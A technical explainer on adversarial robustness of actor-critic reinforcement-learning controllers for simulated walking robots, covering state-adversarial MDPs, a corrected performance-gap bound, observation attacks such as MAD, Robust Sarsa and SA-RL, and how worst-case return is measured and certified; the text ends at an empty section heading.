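# Regularising actor-critic policies against perturbed states, and the trade-off between worst-case and average return

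## Actor-critic agents and errors in what they observe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, adjusting it so that its actions earn more reward. For robots and other machines with continuous controls, the common algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks: an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. A controller trained this way can walk or steer very well in its simulator and still fail when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. One family of remedies adds a term to the training loss that penalises the actor for choosing different actions in nearby states. This regularisation often raises the return under the worst sensor errors, but in some tasks it lowers the return when the readings are correct.

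### A walking robot as a decision process

One example is the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard simulated robot with a torso and two legs that moves only in a vertical plane. At each 0.008-second step, the controller receives 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities) and sends back six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The reward for each step is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2.0 metres, or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees).

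The 17 numbers are the state s, the six torques are the action a, and the points are the reward r. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point that the walker earns 100 steps from now counts for 0.37 of a point today.

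The value V(s) of a policy π is the expected return when the walking robot starts in state s and follows π. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state. If the robot is tipping forward, a torque that swings the free leg under the body has a positive advantage, and one that locks the knee probably has a negative one.

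### How the actor learns

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. Its actor outputs a single action π(s) for each state. During training the robot acts with some noise added to its torques, so that it explores, and a buffer stores every transition (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state. The algorithm then draws random batches from the buffer. For each stored transition it computes a target for the critic,

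y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′)),

and moves Q(s, a) towards y by reducing the squared difference. Q′ and π′ are copies of the two networks that follow the originals slowly. Without them the target shifts at every update, and learning tends to diverge.

Searching over all torques for the best ones at every step is too slow, so DDPG uses the critic's gradient to improve the actor. It differentiates the critic's estimate with respect to the action and passes that gradient back into the actor's weights. If a little more torque at the left knee would raise the estimated return, the update shifts the weights to produce it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) writes the actor's objective as a loss to minimise, −E[Q(s, π(s))], averaged over states from the buffer. Two later algorithms, TD3 and SAC, also learn from stored transitions and update the actor to increase a learned Q.

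*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh episodes. Its actor outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over torques, from which the robot draws its action. The critic learns only V. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates the advantage of every action the robot took. The simplest estimate adds the discounted rewards over the next stretch of steps to the discounted V of the state where the stretch ends, then subtracts V of the state where it began. Actions with a positive estimate should then become more probable.

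The danger is in going too far on one batch. Let ρ be the probability density of the action under the new policy divided by its density under the policy that collected the data, and let c be a small number such as 0.2. (Schulman and colleagues call it ε, a letter that work on attacks uses for something else.) PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ),

where the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. For an action with positive advantage, the expression stops growing once the action has become 20 per cent more likely. For an action with negative advantage, it stops growing once the action has become 20 per cent less likely. If ρ has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the full cost remains. On seven simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82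 with c = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

Both objectives evaluate the actor only at the states in the batch, so the neural network can output quite different torques at states very close to them.

### An attacker on the observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied what follows from that freedom in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an attacker ν to the MDP. When the walker is in state s, the attacker sees s and reports a false state ν(s). The actor receives only this report and chooses torques a from π(·|ν(s)). The simulator applies them to the walker in its true state, so the reward and next state depend on s and a. The attacker can therefore do harm only by leading the actor to choose torques that suit a posture the robot is not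 in.

An attacker who could report anything would make the problem trivial, so ν(s) must lie in a perturbation set B(s). The usual choice is a box,

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i },

where ε is the budget. Zhang and colleagues measure it on normalised readings and use ε = 0.05 for the walker, roughly a twentieth of each reading's ordinary spread.

The box is convenient but a bit crude, because it allows errors up to the same size in every reading. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, added a constant offset to one reading at a time on Hopper, a one-legged robot similar to the walker. Its PPO policy scored 3,548 with correct readings. An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the score almost unchanged at 3,584, but the same offset in the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 415.

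For a fixed policy the attacker faces an ordinary MDP of its own, in which the "action" is the false report and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The lowest value it can force therefore obeys a recursive equation:

V_wc(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γV_wc(s′) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ).

The minimum is over the return from future steps as well as the present one. A strong attacker may therefore choose a false observation that does not reduce the walker's reward now but leaves it off balance half a second later.

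Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder. In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every state at once. Zhang and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that this may not hold in the state-adversarial process, where raising the value of one state can lower the value of another. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that such a policy may not exist even if the agent can remember past observations. At least when states and actions are finite, there is a policy that maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states, as Han, Su and colleagues (2022) proved for teams of agents in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*. This is a good reason to judge policies by their return from the start of an episode.

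Changed dynamics are a different problem from observation errors. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but how the world responds is uncertain because, say, a leg may be heavier or the floor slippery. For example, the walker's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9 up to version 4, and version 5 gave both feet 1.9. A policy trained on the old body and run on the new one would get correct readings, but the robot would slide differently.

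### Random noise and unfamiliar states

Most sensor error is not caused by an attacker. If the noise comes from a fixed distribution, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities. An attacker's reports have no such fixed probabilities, because the most harmful report depends on the agent's policy. Once the attacker's strategy is fixed, however, the problem is again a partially observable MDP, and memory can help a great deal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a small grid with traps where the attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The policy that is optimal without an attacker repeatedly led the agent into a trap, even though it was computed exactly, without a neural network. A policy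 with a small memory, computed against that particular attacker, got close to a perfect score.

The same paper compares random noise with a learned attacker, a network trained to lower the policy's return, and gives both the same budget. A PPO walker scored 4,472 with correct readings, 3,007 under uniform random noise and 1,086 under the learned attacker. For Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, the figures were 5,687, 5,261 and −872; the negative score means the attacker made it move backwards. The noise figures vary a lot between training runs. In the 2020 paper, another PPO walker lost only 3 per cent to random noise of the same budget.

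Noise is much milder than an attack largely because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose a torque responds linearly to d readings, with weight gᵢ on reading i. An attacker can move every reading by ε in its harmful direction at once, which shifts the torque by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Independent errors drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] typically shift it by ε√(g₁² + … + g_d²)/√3. With equal weights, the attacker's shift is √(3d) times larger, or about 7 times for the walker's 17 readings. If one reading carries all the weight, the factor is only 1.7. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) similarly shows that random noise must be about √d times longer than the worst perturbation to change a linear classifier's decision. Random errors also tend to cancel from one step to the next, whereas an attacker can keep pushing the same way. Good behaviour under noise is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour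 at the worst point in the box.

A state unlike any in training is a separate problem, because the readings may be accurate. Suppose a shove puts the walker into a deep crouch that it never reached while learning. The actor still outputs six torques, but it has no training data for that posture, and the budget ε doesn't limit how far the crouch is from the states seen in training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats generalisation to unseen scenarios separately from robustness to perturbation. In practice the two problems overlap. A false reading can describe a combination of angles and velocities that the robot never produces, and a successful attack soon puts the robot into postures it has never been in.

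### The performance gap and the regularised loss

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write J(π) for the expected return when the readings are correct, the nominal return, and J(π^wc) for the expected return under the most harmful attacker that B(s) allows, the worst-case return. The performance gap is

J(π) − J(π^wc).

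Nobody can compute J(π^wc) exactly for a robot like the walker. Experiments report the return under a particular attacker, which is an upper bound on J(π^wc). The 2021 walker's return fell from 4,472 to 1,086 under attack, so its gap was at least 3,386, ignoring sampling error. These scores add up the raw rewards of an episode, while the definitions use discounted rewards. A small gap doesn't by itself make a policy good, since a walker that sends the same torques whatever it observes has a gap of zero but falls over.

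False readings do harm only by changing actions, so it is natural to penalise the change in action, which requires a distance between action distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/q) over samples from P, where p and q are the densities. It has no upper limit and can change when P and Q are swapped. Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, but it never exceeds √(KL/2), so an algorithm can reduce the KL divergence instead. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). If a false reading moves the mean torque at one joint by 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.125, so the total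 variation is at most 0.25. Its exact value is 0.20. A DDPG actor is deterministic, so any change of action, however small, gives a total variation of 1. Its penalties instead use the distance between the two actions, which Zhang and colleagues justify by imagining a little Gaussian noise around each.

The regularised loss for the actor then has the general form

L = L_return + λ · E[ D( π(·|s), π(·|s_ref) ) ].

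L_return is the ordinary loss, which is −E[Q(s, π(s))] for DDPG and the clipped objective with its sign reversed for PPO. D is one of the distances above, and the average is over visited states s. The penalty weight λ controls how strongly the loss penalises inconsistency. Setting λ to zero recovers the original algorithm, while at very large values the policy with the lowest loss is the walker that ignores its readings. The reference state s_ref can be the point in B(s) that changes the action most, a random neighbour of s, or a state from outside the training data. A bound by Zhang and colleagues supports the first choice, because it limits the performance gap by the largest total variation distance within B(s).

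## Why similar actions at nearby states limit the loss under attack

Since false readings do harm only by changing the walker's torques, they should not cost much if the actor chooses nearly the same torques everywhere in B(s). In 2020 Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. For every starting state s₀,

V(s₀) − V_wc(s₀) ≤ α · max over all s, and all ŝ in B(s), of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ).

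Here D_TV is the total variation distance and α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward from a single step. Because α depends only on the task, the total variation distance is the only factor on the right-hand side that training can change, which is the reason to penalise it.

### Comparing two policies

The proof begins by treating the attacker as part of the policy. Against a fixed policy π, the most harmful attacker follows a fixed rule ν* that assigns one false report to each true state. Together, the attacker and actor form an ordinary policy for the original MDP, π^wc, which draws its action in true state s from π(·|ν*(s)). The performance gap J(π) − J(π^wc) is therefore the difference in return between two policies for the same task.

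A bound on that difference already existed. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to guarantee that a training update would not make a robot much worse or much less safe, so they worked out how far the returns of any two policies can differ. Their argument needs a count of where each policy spends its time. Let

d^π(s) = (1−γ) · [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

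be the discounted share of time that π spends in state s, and let r_π(s) be the expected reward of its next step there. The return J(π) is then the sum of d^π(s)·r_π(s) over all states, divided by 1−γ. Subtracting the same expression for π^wc and rearranging gives

J(π) − J(π^wc) = [ Σ d^π(s)·(r_π(s) − r_wc(s)) + Σ (d^π(s) − d^wc(s))·r_wc(s) ] / (1−γ).

The first sum is the immediate loss, which arises when the two policies choose different torques in the same posture. If their total variation distance in state s is δ, their expected rewards there differ by at most 2δ·max|R|, because a fraction δ of the probability moves from some actions to others, and at worst this replaces a reward of max|R| with one of −max|R|.

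The second sum is the drift. A wrong torque now leaves the walker in a different posture at the next step, and it may go on being in different postures even if every later torque is right. Achiam and colleagues proved that

Σ |d^π(s) − d^wc(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E[D_TV],

where the average is over the states that π visits. One step's disagreement displaces at most 2·E[D_TV] of probability. The displaced part may never return, but its later steps carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ).

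Adding the immediate loss and the drift gives

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ 2·max|R| · [ 1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² ] · E[D_TV] = 2·max|R|/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV].

The constant reflects that a changed action can change the reward by as much as 2·max|R|, can happen at any of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps that matter, and can have consequences that last for another 1/(1−γ) steps. Since ν*(s) is unknown during training, the derivation ends by replacing D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ν*(s))) with the largest distance that any report in B(s) can produce.

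### The corrected constant and the average over states

Andam and colleagues published this final form in September 2026. Zhang and colleagues had dropped the factor 1/(1−γ) from the immediate loss, so their constant has a 1 in its place. At γ = 0.99 and max|R| = 1, their constant is 19,802 and the corrected one is 20,000, so the error made no practical difference in experiments.

It does make the 2020 inequality false as stated. Imagine a walker that earns 1 point for every step on its feet and loses 1 point for every step after a fall. One action makes it fall at once, and it can't get up again. With correct readings it never takes that action, but under attack it takes it with probability δ at each step. The gap works out as

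2δ / [ (1−γ)(1−γ+γδ) ].

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.00001 this is 0.1998. The 2020 theorem allows at most 0.1980, and the corrected one allows 0.2000.

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) had already derived the same inequality, with the right constant, for an expert and a network trained to copy it, taking the average over the states the expert visits. The attacked policy corresponds to the network here, because it is in effect a bad copy of the unattacked policy.

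The change from a maximum over all states to an average over visited ones matters more. No algorithm can search every posture of a robot with 17 continuous readings. In their penalty for PPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum over the states in the sampled episodes, calling it "more practical". Training therefore reduced a different quantity from the one in the theorem's bound from the start. A small average doesn't imply a small maximum, since the actor's actions could vary smoothly along its normal gait but change abruptly in some posture it never reaches. That abrupt change would make the 2020 bound useless but wouldn't affect the averaged one. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, had stated an averaged version a year earlier, though with the uncorrected constant.

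The average can run over the postures of the unattacked walker, even though an attack soon takes the robot to other postures, because the attacked and unattacked walkers can be in exactly the same posture until the attack first changes an action. After that, the bound already uses the worst case, so how the actor would behave in the new postures no longer matters.

The match with training is still not exact. PPO's batch comes from the policy before the update, π_k, while the bound requires the states visited by the new policy π. Andam and colleagues account for the difference by adding a term equal to 2α times the average total variation between π and π_k, using the corrected α. They rely on PPO's clipping to keep that term small, but clipping only discourages large updates and doesn't strictly limit them. DDPG's buffer is probably a worse match, because it mixes states from many earlier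 policies.

### How small the change of action must be

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack on any policy can reduce it by more than 200. The constant in the bound is 20,000, so the bound is informative only when the average total variation is below 0.01. In general this threshold is 1−γ, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change it, because that multiplies the constant and the largest possible loss by the same factor.

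A total variation of 0.01 means, roughly, that the attacker can change one action in a hundred, which is about one action over the hundred or so steps that matter at this discount factor. The theorem gives no guarantee for larger total variations.

For a Gaussian policy, the threshold limits how far a false report may move the mean action. If the mean of one torque moves by Δ and the standard deviation σ stays the same, Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), gives a total variation of at most Δ/(2σ). This is below 0.01 whenever the mean moves by less than 0.02 standard deviations. PPO penalties usually contain the KL divergence itself, whose average must stay below 0.0002.

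The table compares the bound with the true gap for the walker that can't get up. The second column gives the shift in the mean for which Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by the value in the first column.

| Average total variation | Shift of the mean | Bound on the gap | True gap for the falling walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002σ | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.002σ | 20 | 18.2 |
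| 0.01 | 0.02σ | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2σ | 2,000 | 183.5 |

Pinsker's inequality is not to blame for these tiny shifts. Pedley and colleagues use a sharper formula for Gaussians with equal variance, Δ/(√(2π)·σ), which only raises the permitted shift from 0.02 to 0.025 standard deviations. (The corresponding formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper is twice as large, because it omits a factor of ½ from the definition of total variation.)

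In Pedley and colleagues' experiments σ is 0.1, so the mean torque could move by 0.0025 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a torque responds linearly to the readings, with weights g₁ to g₁₇, an attacker with the walker's budget of 0.05 can shift it by 0.05·(|g₁| + … + |g₁₇|). The absolute values of the weights would therefore have to add up to less than 0.05. Shifting all 17 readings by their full ordinary spread, each in the direction that adds to the change, would then change the torque by less than 0.05. A walker that reacts so weakly probably could not catch itself when it tips.

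The proof's inequalities aren't especially loose either. For the falling walker, the bound is nearly exact at small δ and still within a factor of two at the threshold. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) also gives an example showing that the factor 1/(1−γ)² is unavoidable in the worst case. The bound is loose for real robots because it must hold for every task with the same discount factor and reward range, including tasks where a single mistake is permanent. A tighter guarantee would need to use a property of the task, such as how quickly the walker recovers from a stumble.

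The policies that the theorem covers well also differ from those that experimenters test. The calculation above relies on a policy that draws its actions at random, but the nominal returns that Andam and colleagues report for their final policies come from deterministic versions. Any change in a deterministic action counts as a total variation of 1, so the bound is then informative only if, in more than 99 per cent of visited states, no false report can alter the action at all. A controller that switches between a few fixed settings might meet this condition, but a network with smoothly varying torques would not.

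### What the bound leaves out

The theorem limits the gap between two returns but doesn't guarantee that either is high. The right-hand side is zero for a policy that ignores its observations, such as the walker that always sends the same torques, even if its return is low.

A policy with a gap of zero can still earn a low return, as Zhang and colleagues' own small example shows. The task has three states and two actions, each step gives a reward of one or zero, and the attacker may report any state in place of any other. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without an attacker earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns 0, because the attacker can always make it choose the wrong action. A policy that flips a coin, which they call an "extreme case" of the theorem, earns 50 from every state, attacked or not. Always taking the first action earns 100 from two of the states and nothing from the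 third, while always taking the second earns about 33 from each. These last three policies all have a gap of zero, although their returns differ widely.

This would be a fatal objection to minimising the penalty alone. The regularised loss also contains the ordinary return, and rearranging the theorem shows why the combination makes sense:

J(π^wc) ≥ J(π) − α · E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) ].

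Increasing the right-hand side raises the lower bound on the worst-case return, so it would be natural to train on exactly this expression, with α as the penalty weight.

Maximising the guaranteed floor directly would work badly at γ = 0.99. With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so any policy whose average total variation exceeds 0.01 scores below 100 − 200 = −100. A policy that ignores its readings incurs no penalty and scores at least −100. The training objective would therefore rank a walker that falls over at once, whatever it observes, above any walker that reacts to its readings enough to cross the threshold. Achiam and colleagues had a similar problem with their own bound, whose penalties they describe as "quite steep" when γ is close to 1, and they limited the size of each update instead. Robust training usually keeps the penalty but finds its weight λ by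 trial. The theorem then justifies the form of the penalty, but the algorithm no longer maximises the guaranteed floor.

The other omission concerns what a changed action costs. Total variation measures how much the action distribution changes, whether the new actions are nearly as good as the old ones or throw the robot to the ground. The exact loss depends on the advantage:

J(π) − J(π^wc) = −E[ A(s, a) ] / (1−γ),

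where A is the advantage under the unattacked policy, and the states and actions in the average are those of the attacked one. Suppose one action earns 1 point, another earns 0.99, and neither affects what happens next. An attacker who swaps them at every step produces a total variation of 1 and costs the agent 1 point of return in all. For the falling walker, a total variation of 0.01 costs 100.5 points. So the attack with a hundred times the total variation does about a hundredth of the damage, and the bound ranks the two the wrong way round.

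Something similar happens on the simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO walker by searching B(s) for the report that changes the action most, and its average score fell only from 4,619 to 4,469. A different attack with the same budget used a learned estimate of Q to search for the report that leads to the worst action, and the score fell to 914. The difference was much smaller on Humanoid, a more complex robot with 376 readings, where the two attacks reduced a score of 5,271 to 1,140 and 1,036. Both attacks are approximate searches, so either may have missed the report it was looking for. Still, the walker's result suggests that many of the largest changes of action in B(s) do little harm to the robot's score, and the penalty discourages them as strongly as the dangerous ones. Andam and colleagues also derive bounds that include the advantage, and so partly account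 for how much each change lowers the return.

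## How worst-case return is measured

The return under any one attacker is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so experimenters attack a policy in several ways and report the lowest score. An attack that makes a simulated walking robot fall over proves that the policy can fail, but if the robot keeps walking, the score doesn't show whether the policy is robust or the search for an attacker was poor.

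### What each attack optimises

Random noise optimises nothing. It draws each false report uniformly from B(s), and serves mainly as a baseline for attacks that do search.

The critic attack uses an action-value function Q to search for a harmful false report. It starts from the true state s and moves the report ŝ in small steps within B(s), each in the direction that most reduces Q(s, π(ŝ)). The first argument stays at s because the robot is still in that state. An earlier version used ŝ in both places, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that correcting this made the attack more successful. The attack's strength still depends on the quality of the critic. PPO has a further problem because its critic learns only V. A low V(ŝ) means that the posture described by ŝ would be bad to be in, but reporting ŝ may not lead the actor to choose bad torques in s.

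Maximal action difference (MAD) needs no critic. It looks for the report that maximises the KL divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ). For a Gaussian policy with a fixed σᵢ at each joint i, this means maximising

Σ (μᵢ(s) − μᵢ(ŝ))² / σᵢ²

over ŝ in B(s), where μᵢ is the mean torque. The SA penalty for PPO is half of this same maximum, added up over the visited states, so training minimises almost exactly what the attack maximises. A good score against MAD is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it mostly confirms that the optimiser did its job. One of Zhang and colleagues' Hopper policies, trained with the SA penalty, scored 3,704 with correct readings and 3,443 under MAD, but only 1,236 under their other new attack.

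That attack, Robust Sarsa (RS), replaces the training critic with a new Q learned for the finished policy. The experimenter records the policy running without interference and repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy took next. An extra term penalises Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since a jagged Q gives the attack misleading gradients. RS then searches for ŝ in the same way as the critic attack. Because this Q comes from unattacked episodes, RS picks the false report that would do the most harm if every later report were correct. It can't plan a series of false reports that together cause a fall.

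SA-RL trains a network, usually with PPO, to solve the attacker's own MDP. The network outputs a change to every reading, and the attack clips the result to B(s). An exact solution would give the worst-case return, but a trained network only approximates one. SA-RL has to run the policy many times but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues tried all of these attacks on ordinary PPO policies. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, like the walker.

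| Robot | Correct readings | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The critic attack did less damage than random noise to both the walker and HalfCheetah. Anyone who tested only with the critic attack and random noise would have concluded that HalfCheetah still scored thousands of points under attack, but the SA-RL attack could make it run backwards.

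A later attack, PA-AD, uses a network to choose the action the attacker wants the agent to take. It then uses a gradient step to search B(s) for the perturbed state that brings the actor's output closest to that action. For the walker, the network has to learn six outputs, compared with 17 for SA-RL's network, and the difference is larger for robots with more sensors. The gradient step, however, requires access to the actor's weights.

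Learned attackers don't always produce the lowest return, although they have a stronger theoretical basis. For a recurrent PPO policy controlling a walker, Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 1,523 under the learned SA-RL attack and 1,259 under RS.

### How many attackers a test needs

RS, SA-RL and PA-AD all involve training a network, so their strength depends on learning rates and similar settings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined whether the best settings carry over from one policy to another. They trained agents with six defences and ran PA-AD against each with 432 combinations of settings. The strongest 5 per cent of combinations, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences. An attacker tuned against one policy may therefore be weak against another, and an experimenter who reuses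 old attackers on a new defence will probably overestimate its robustness.

Their remedy, published in September 2026, was to test each agent against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 RS. The ranges they list give 776 settings, each trained from three random seeds. Earlier studies used roughly 30 to 200 attackers. In Andam and colleagues' paper on the unified bounds, the same test took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one robot, and 33,168 for eight methods on three robots. Training one of the policies takes two or three hours. A smaller search takes less computation but is weaker. When Andam and colleagues sampled up to 56 RS settings at random, none of the attacks beat the strongest one from the full grid.

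Even this many attackers can all miss the same weakness in a policy, because PPO trained all the SA-RL and PA-AD networks among them. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares attackers trained with PPO and with SAC. A robustly trained walker scored 4,101 against SA-RL and 3,967 against PA-AD when PPO trained the attackers, but only 293 and 281 when SAC did. On Hopper, the PPO attackers were stronger. The robustly trained policy scored 1,528 and 2,188 against them, and over 3,200 against both SAC attackers. Testing with either algorithm alone would have overstated the worst-case return of one of the two robots.

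Averaging over many attackers can hide an agent's worst failures. When Andam and colleagues compared five agents under the 432 PA-AD attacks, an agent whose return fell to almost nothing under some attacks ranked first by both mean and median, above the agent without such collapses. They recommend using the minimum, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The choice of percentage can change which method ranks higher. On the walker, their own method beat the SA penalty when they averaged over the worst 2 per cent of attackers or fewer, but lost to it at higher percentages.

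CVaR, here the average return over the worst 5 per cent of attackers, is less sensitive than the minimum to one lucky attacker, but it does not estimate the worst-case return. It also depends on the grid of attackers, since adding a few hundred with useless learning rates would raise it without any change in the policy.

### Which agent to report

Training the same algorithm twice can produce policies that differ greatly in robustness, so researchers have to choose which one to report. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with identical settings. They ranked the agents by their lowest score under noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, then ran SA-RL against only the median agent. Andam and colleagues took agents from a search over training settings and discarded those with a poor nominal return. They tested the remaining agents against 40 RS attackers, discarded those that did poorly,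 ran the full attack on the rest and reported the best agent.

The median agent shows what a typical training run produces, while the best agent shows what is achievable with a search and a large attack budget. The best agent's reported score is also slightly inflated, because the same score is used to select it, and part of its lead over the other agents is luck. If the robust method's agent is chosen by its return under attack and the ordinary PPO agent by its nominal return, the robust method will also seem to sacrifice more average return than it has to.

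The ± figures in these tables usually exclude variation between training runs. In the 2021 paper, they give the spread over 50 episodes of a single agent. One walker agent scored 2,908 ± 1,136 under SA-RL, so the standard error of its mean is about 160, not counting variation from retraining. When training stops can matter more. A Hopper agent from Zhang and colleagues' study scored 3,181 under RS four-fifths of the way through training and 2,244 at the end.

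Andam and colleagues run 1,000 episodes per attack, which reduces sampling error. However, they report the interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of episodes. This is a strange choice for measuring failures because it can exclude them. A walker that scores 4,000 in 80 per cent of episodes and falls at once in the rest has an expected return of about 3,200 but an interquartile mean of 4,000.

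Some papers report the loss under attack as a fraction of the nominal return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports both a worst return of 2,355 and a "worst-case robustness" score of −0.539 for an Ant policy. The two measures can rank policies differently. One of Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah agents dropped from 3,632 to 3,028, a loss of 17 per cent, and another from 6,157 to 4,806, a loss of 22 per cent. The first lost a smaller share, but the second earned more under attack. Percentages also depend on arbitrary features of the reward. If a walker that never falls drops from 4,000 points to 3,000 over 1,000 steps, it loses a quarter. Without the one point per step for staying upright, the same behaviour would score 3,000 and 2,000, a loss of a third. Reporting absolute return under attack next to nominal return avoids both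 problems.

These numbers are hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, ε. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark, sets ε at 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for the walker and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, the values that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021. Using the same values makes papers easier to compare, but only partly, because ε applies to normalised readings. For example, the software of Andam and colleagues stores the mean and variance of each agent's training readings with that agent. An agent that fell often during training has probably seen a wider range of postures, so the same ε allows larger physical errors.

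### Guarantees from below

A certificate is a lower bound on the return under any attack within the budget, so the worst-case return must lie between the certificate and the return under the strongest attack tried. One way to get a certificate is to compute guaranteed limits on how far a network's action can move within B(s) and put them into the theorem of the previous section. At γ = 0.99, the resulting certificate is nearly always too loose to use.

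A more productive approach adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the readings before the actor receives them. An attacker who shifts the readings then only shifts the centre of a cloud of noisy observations, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the shift has length δ, their total variation distance is

2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose an episode's score lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker alters only the first observation. The expected score can then fall by at most this distance. With σ = 0.05 and a shift of 0.05, the distance is 0.38, so a noisy policy that averages 0.8 is certain to keep 0.42. With a shift of 0.2 the distance is 0.95 and nothing remains of the guarantee. In practice the 0.8 is itself an estimate from sampled episodes, so the method subtracts a margin for sampling error and the certificate holds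 with, say, 99 per cent confidence.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended such certificates from the expected return to

(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is the return of an episode. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so unreliable policies score lower. A policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability has an expected return of 0.5, but with β = −0.6 its value is 0.43.

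The experiments used policies trained with different degrees of risk aversion on a simulated lunar lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine that wears out. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than ordinary training, even for plain expected return. On the lander, the certificate improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then declined at −0.8. The machine task illustrates why moderate risk aversion helps. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes some threshold, and a cautious policy sets that threshold lower, so a misread gauge is less likely to delay a repair. A policy that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

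These certificates are still far from covering the attacks on the walker. Li and colleagues consider policies that choose among a few discrete actions, and their guarantee applies to the noisy policy, which may have a lower return than the original. Their attack budget, at most 1 on the lander, covers the whole episode, and the derivation assumes that the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. The walker's attacker may change each of 17 readings by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, for a total shift of length 6.5.

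### When the worst case is a safety violation

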